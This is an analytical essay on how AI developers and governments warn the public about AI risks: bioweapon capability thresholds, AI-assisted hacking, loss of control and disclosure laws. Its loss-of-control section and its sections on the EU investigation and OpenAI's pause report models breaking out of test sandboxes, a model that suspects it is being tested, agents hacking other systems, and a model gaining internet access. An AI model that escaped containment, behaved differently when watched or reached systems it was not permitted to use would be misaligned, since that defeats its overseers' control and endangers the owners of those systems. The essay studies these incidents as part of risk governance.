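Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. Its safety policy requires them if a model reaches a danger threshold, or if the company cannot yet show that the model is well short of one. British officials followed similar logic when they banned cattle offal in case BSE could infect people, but they told the public that beef was safe. By contrast, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, named the danger on the day of the launch. He told TIME that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising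 novices on biological weapons in internal tests, and that someone could try to make something like COVID (Perrigo, 2025).

Anthropic's warning about Opus 4 was good by the standards of an interim warning. Anthropic explained what it suspected, what evidence was missing and what precaution it was taking. It also wrote that it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but gave no date for deciding.

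The company now distinguishes two dangerous capabilities. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It has *CB-2* capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of such weapon.

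In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. On 1 September it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passed even the CB-1 threshold. It again assumed that the model did, and rated the risk of catastrophe with the safeguards in place as "low, but still not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, gives the same two conclusions.

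"Low, but still not negligible" is a better description of a risk than the British government's "remote", because people can remove the doubt only by quoting half of the sentence. However, people did quote half of a sentence from the Southwood Report and leave out the doubt.

Anthropic published much of its evidence on Mythos 5.1, and the evidence is mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers scores above 0.80 notable. In another exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists worked on protecting crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general microbiologists from that of plant-disease specialists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise.

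Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model were less impressed. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biologists gave it a median of 2 and one chemist gave it 0. Reviewers found errors of scale and dose figures that were guesses, and people who did not know enough to challenge the model's mistakes repeated them. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace rare specialists.

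The company made the same judgement about Mythos 5.2 in November. On one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but asked what higher number would have changed the company's mind. If nobody has set a threshold and each model is a little better than the last, the company can keep deciding that the latest model hasn't reached it. The blogger also doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in capability.

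Most people cannot take a targeted precaution against a virus that somebody might design with a chatbot. But companies that make DNA to order can check their customers more carefully, and health departments can look harder for unusual outbreaks. D in the earlier formula is therefore well above zero for these organizations and close to zero for nearly everyone else. Naming the danger publicly mostly lets outsiders check whether the AI company is dealing with it.

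### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct public test of the suspicion, which took place soon after the May 2025 warning. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods and materials for themselves.

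| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

These results do not show that the May 2025 safeguards were a false alarm. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 300 people in each group for a good chance of detecting even a doubling. The participants with AI also got further on average before they stopped. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success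 on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 2.6.

The trial is good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do a virologist's work. It is weaker evidence about a rare, talented novice, and weaker still about models released a year later.

Caution has drawbacks while a risk remains uncertain. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, because people with bad intentions can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Two months later it reduced these blocks by about 85% while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The original blocks had evidently turned away many harmless users. Their lost time, which falls mainly on biologists, counts toward X, the burden of precautions.

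### AI-assisted hacking

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned business leaders that AI was about to transform hacking. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies' advice to organisations, which they acknowledged was not new, was to connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, deal with equipment that no longer gets updates, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in.

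The warning therefore names a new hazard but recommends old, general precautions. Naming the hazard still makes the advice about fixes more useful to some readers, because AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. A power company that updates its systems every three months has a reason to update more often, though the warning adds almost nothing to the general advice for someone whose phone updates itself overnight.

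NSA (2026) followed in September with a guide to basic security, ranked by effectiveness and divided into stages so that organisations could start with the quickest improvements. The agency cautioned that the steps would not stop every kind of attack. At a security conference that month, a panellist named Bilnoski argued that AI had made hackers faster but had not changed how they get into systems, as CIO Dive reported.

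The June forecast soon looked right. On 24 November Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. It considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and believed that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

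If the NCSC is right, this case is like hand-washing, where one set of general precautions covers almost everything. There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, an agency can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and the cleverest ones are probably the hardest to notice. Second, more attacks will get through if attacks become more common, even if precautions stop the same share of them. If good practice stops 95% of attacks and AI makes attacks ten times as common, an organisation will suffer half as many successful attacks as it would have suffered before with no protection at all.

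Many organisations also cannot follow the advice quickly. A hospital may know that its scanner runs on unsupported software but have no money to replace it. Repeating the general warning will not help, but an alert that attackers are now exploiting that software might persuade the hospital to disconnect the scanner this week. Agencies need both general advice and specific alerts because they serve different purposes.

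### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months before the Five Eyes statement, Anthropic acted on a more specific suspicion by withholding its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it judged the model too good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. This gave defenders a head start, as coordinated disclosure does, but with a tool that could find thousands of flaws.

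Outsiders had to decide whether to believe Anthropic. In April, thezvi openly took the company at its word in *Claude Mythos*, because it had demonstrated real flaws, the biggest technology firms were cooperating, and a bluff would quickly have backfired. thezvi also recalled that OpenAI held back GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 over a worry that was reasonable at the time, although the model proved harmless.

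*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The warning was therefore at least partly right. Such a warning can last about seven months, because other developers would be expected to reach the same point by about November.

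Anthropic itself moved faster, releasing Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were good enough (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By late September it was selling Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test the company reported.

Safeguards may have improved after the April alarm, in which case the alarm need not have been exaggerated nor the later releases reckless. Fable 5 passes risky questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic had found no critical way around the hacking safeguards on Opus 5.5 when it released the model. The company's own misuse report (Anthropic, 2026) also supports this explanation a little. It describes hacking, fraud, biological misuse and other abuse that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case, of illicit copying,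 involved Fable or Mythos. But the report covers only the misuse that Anthropic caught.

If Glasswing's members repaired the worst flaws in time, the restriction may also have prevented the attacks that would have confirmed the warning and shown that the restriction was needed.

### Loss of control and extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was easy to sign because it named the harm without giving a mechanism, a probability or any advice, but those omissions also made it hard to act on.

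The usual mechanism is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it. Nobody has observed this on a dangerous scale, but developers test for early signs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 tests in a sandbox (a sealed computer environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. In most of the tests, a model could solve the task only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tests, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

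This is less reassuring than it would otherwise be, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The company rates the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against its intentions as low. It raised that rating from very low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

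In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported both warnings and a surge of public attention. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

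Hubinger's two judgements are compatible because "10%" refers to systems that companies might build by 2036, while "low-risk" refers to the ones they have now. A reader who hears only one of them will either overestimate the current risk or underestimate the future one.

Hardly anyone can protect themselves against human extinction, but a warning about it can still affect how people vote, which rules they support and where they work. Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI research, gave the most targeted advice in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which only a few thousand people are in a position to follow. However, if the most worried employees leave, less worried ones will run the next test. Hubinger has the same fears and works on reducing the danger, so the right choice may depend on a person's role at the company.

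The action threshold formula gives some idea of when the public warning is worthwhile. Extinction would kill everyone exposed, so L is the full value of a life, say $10 million, rather than the tiny average used for beef-eaters. Suppose the warning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing about a rule that halves the danger, so D is 0.0005. With the other inputs from the worked example, the threshold is about 2.7%. (S should really be zero, because nobody would be left to lose trust in the authority, but that only raises the threshold to 2.9%.) If the chance of bringing about the rule is 1 in 100,000, the threshold is about 23%.

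Two people who agree that the risk of extinction is 10% can still disagree about the warning because one thinks governments will listen and the other doesn't. Surveying experts on the probability of extinction will not settle that disagreement.

### Who must be told

Until recently, developers could keep nearly all their evidence to themselves. Three laws now limit this, and each distinguishes what a developer must tell a regulator from what it must publish:

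| Law | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents "without undue delay"; under a voluntary code, the developer's safety plan and a risk report on each powerful model | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of the safety documents where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | A safety plan and a report with each new model, with some redactions |
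| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | A safety plan, with some redactions |

If a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California also requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public may wait much longer, because the state exempts incident reports from public-records requests and, from 2027, its emergency office is to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. A yearly summary cannot warn anyone in time, though there are good reasons to hide the details of a weakness, as with encryption.

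SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, whether those statements reassure or alarm. British ministers had no such legal duty when they spoke about the safety of beef.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such tests from the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the law is weakest while only the developer knows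 what a model can do.

Employees are often outsiders' first source of information, and the laws protect some of them. SB 53's whistleblower section covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. It protects them if they go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not if they go to a newspaper. Europe's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, protects public warnings in limited cases, such as when a regulator has failed to act or the danger is imminent. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law.

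A researcher with a strong hunch but no evidence of a breach has the least protection, despite being the most like the factory inspector with the grey dust. Coxon's central complaint, that two companies were not acting responsibly, is a judgement about their overall conduct, so it would be hard to fit into a form about one incident.

### OpenAI's pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training, Axios reported. It stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that it now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

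Whether a November account was late depends on the reader. The pause was the precaution, and members of the public could have added nothing to it, so waiting several weeks for the details probably did them no harm. Anyone whose computers the model had reached needed to know the same day. So did other developers, because a gap in one company's containment may well exist in another's, and they could have checked their systems within hours. Regulators needed to know before training resumed, while they could still ask questions about it.

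The law may not have required any of this. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Without death or injury, an incident can still qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A model reaching the internet through a badly configured server would probably not qualify.

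A company can publish an interim notice before it understands the incident. On the first day of the pause, OpenAI could truthfully have written: "A research model gained limited access to the internet. We have stopped training our most capable models while we find out how. We will report what we know by 1 October." Attackers would have learned very little from this, and the date would have made it awkward for OpenAI to resume training without an explanation.

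### Where the health precedents fit

The BSE record suggests that an authority taking a precaution should also admit the danger that prompted it, and Anthropic has mostly done so. It also suggests telling workers about a danger before telling the public. This applies well to security staff and to laboratories that might receive suspicious DNA orders.

The analogy fails because the two cases differ in who holds the evidence. Britain's agriculture ministry had an interest in beef sales, but it did not own the cattle, and any vet could examine a sick cow. Anthropic sells the model, runs many of the tests on it and chooses when to publish the results. Drug companies are a closer comparison because they also test what they sell, but a drug regulator can demand the data and keep the product off the market until it has reviewed them.

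AI developers also write their own evidence thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated research. Revision is sometimes sensible, since the company wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how the models would develop. But a developer that changed a threshold just as test results came in would have trouble convincing the public that the change was justified.

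A careful study of an AI model may also be out of date before anyone reads it. BSE stayed the same disease while Southwood's working party studied it, but AI models change quickly. Hong and colleagues tested the models of summer 2025 and published in February 2026, and within ten months Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. A warning about AI therefore needs an expiry date even more than a terrorism alert does, and it should name the models that the evidence covers.

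Finally, a warning that an AI model is dangerously capable also advertises its capabilities, whereas a warning that beef might be deadly gives customers no reason to buy it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage, just after describing it as the best model on nearly every test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions the company's call for "pacing the frontier" on a page that advertises better performance at a lower cost.

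An AI company's bias is hard to correct for because the company may play down a danger to avoid regulation or play it up to impress investors, and outsiders cannot tell which motive is stronger at a given time. Crawford and Sobel, by contrast, assumed a bias that everybody knows. A company's sacrifices are better evidence than its statements. Anthropic lost sales by withholding Mythos Preview and lost biologists' goodwill by blocking their questions, but it gives up nothing by writing a paragraph about serious damage on a launch page.

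### Alarmism and concealment

Some critics think the warnings are exaggerated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that governments should build defences against many kinds of misuse instead of restricting the technology because of speculative disasters. In 2023, the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors responded to an earlier open letter by arguing that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracts people from the harm companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power.

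Several of the facts above support these critics. Novices with AI were no more likely to finish all three core laboratory tasks than novices without it, the NCSC found nothing novel in the attacks of autumn 2026, and Anthropic removed most of its first blocks on biology. People who warn of extinction also never have to face a clear false alarm, because a decade of survival would not prove them wrong. But the critics' position relies on the pace of change staying manageable. The marked rise that the NCSC saw came within three months of a forecast that many readers could have dismissed as hype.

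Other critics think the companies reveal too little. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of weakening its promises without drawing attention to it. A commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its word by treating Opus 4 only *as if* it had reached the threshold. In August 2026 the public learned from a risk report that the company's filters against biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats by contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The report also disclosed an unreleased Anthropic model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026).

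Investors may get some information that other readers have to search for, just as insurance companies were the ones who knew about the dangers of asbestos in 1918. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of the company's own research. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November, it judged that the model did not have this effect. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3, for a different internal model that thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. The day after the launch, according to thezvi, Anthropic updated a filing for its planned share offering to acknowledge that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

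These critics' case has a weakness too, because much of what they cite comes from Anthropic's own reports, and a company determined to hide its failures would not have published the one about the contractors. Still, the timing of the company's September report on misuse, which described attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons, can look convenient. A news story carried by WDBO pointed out that the report came out two days after a researcher announced a resignation over the company's conduct and shortly before its planned share offering. Readers may think the company was trying to change the subject or advertise its vigilance, but the report may simply have been ready.

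Outside testers can settle some of this. METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But they cannot check Anthropic's judgement about whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold, because nobody has defined which results would count as crossing it. Before testing its next model, Anthropic could give all three a list of the results that would make it declare CB-2 crossed, and let them publish the list after the tests.
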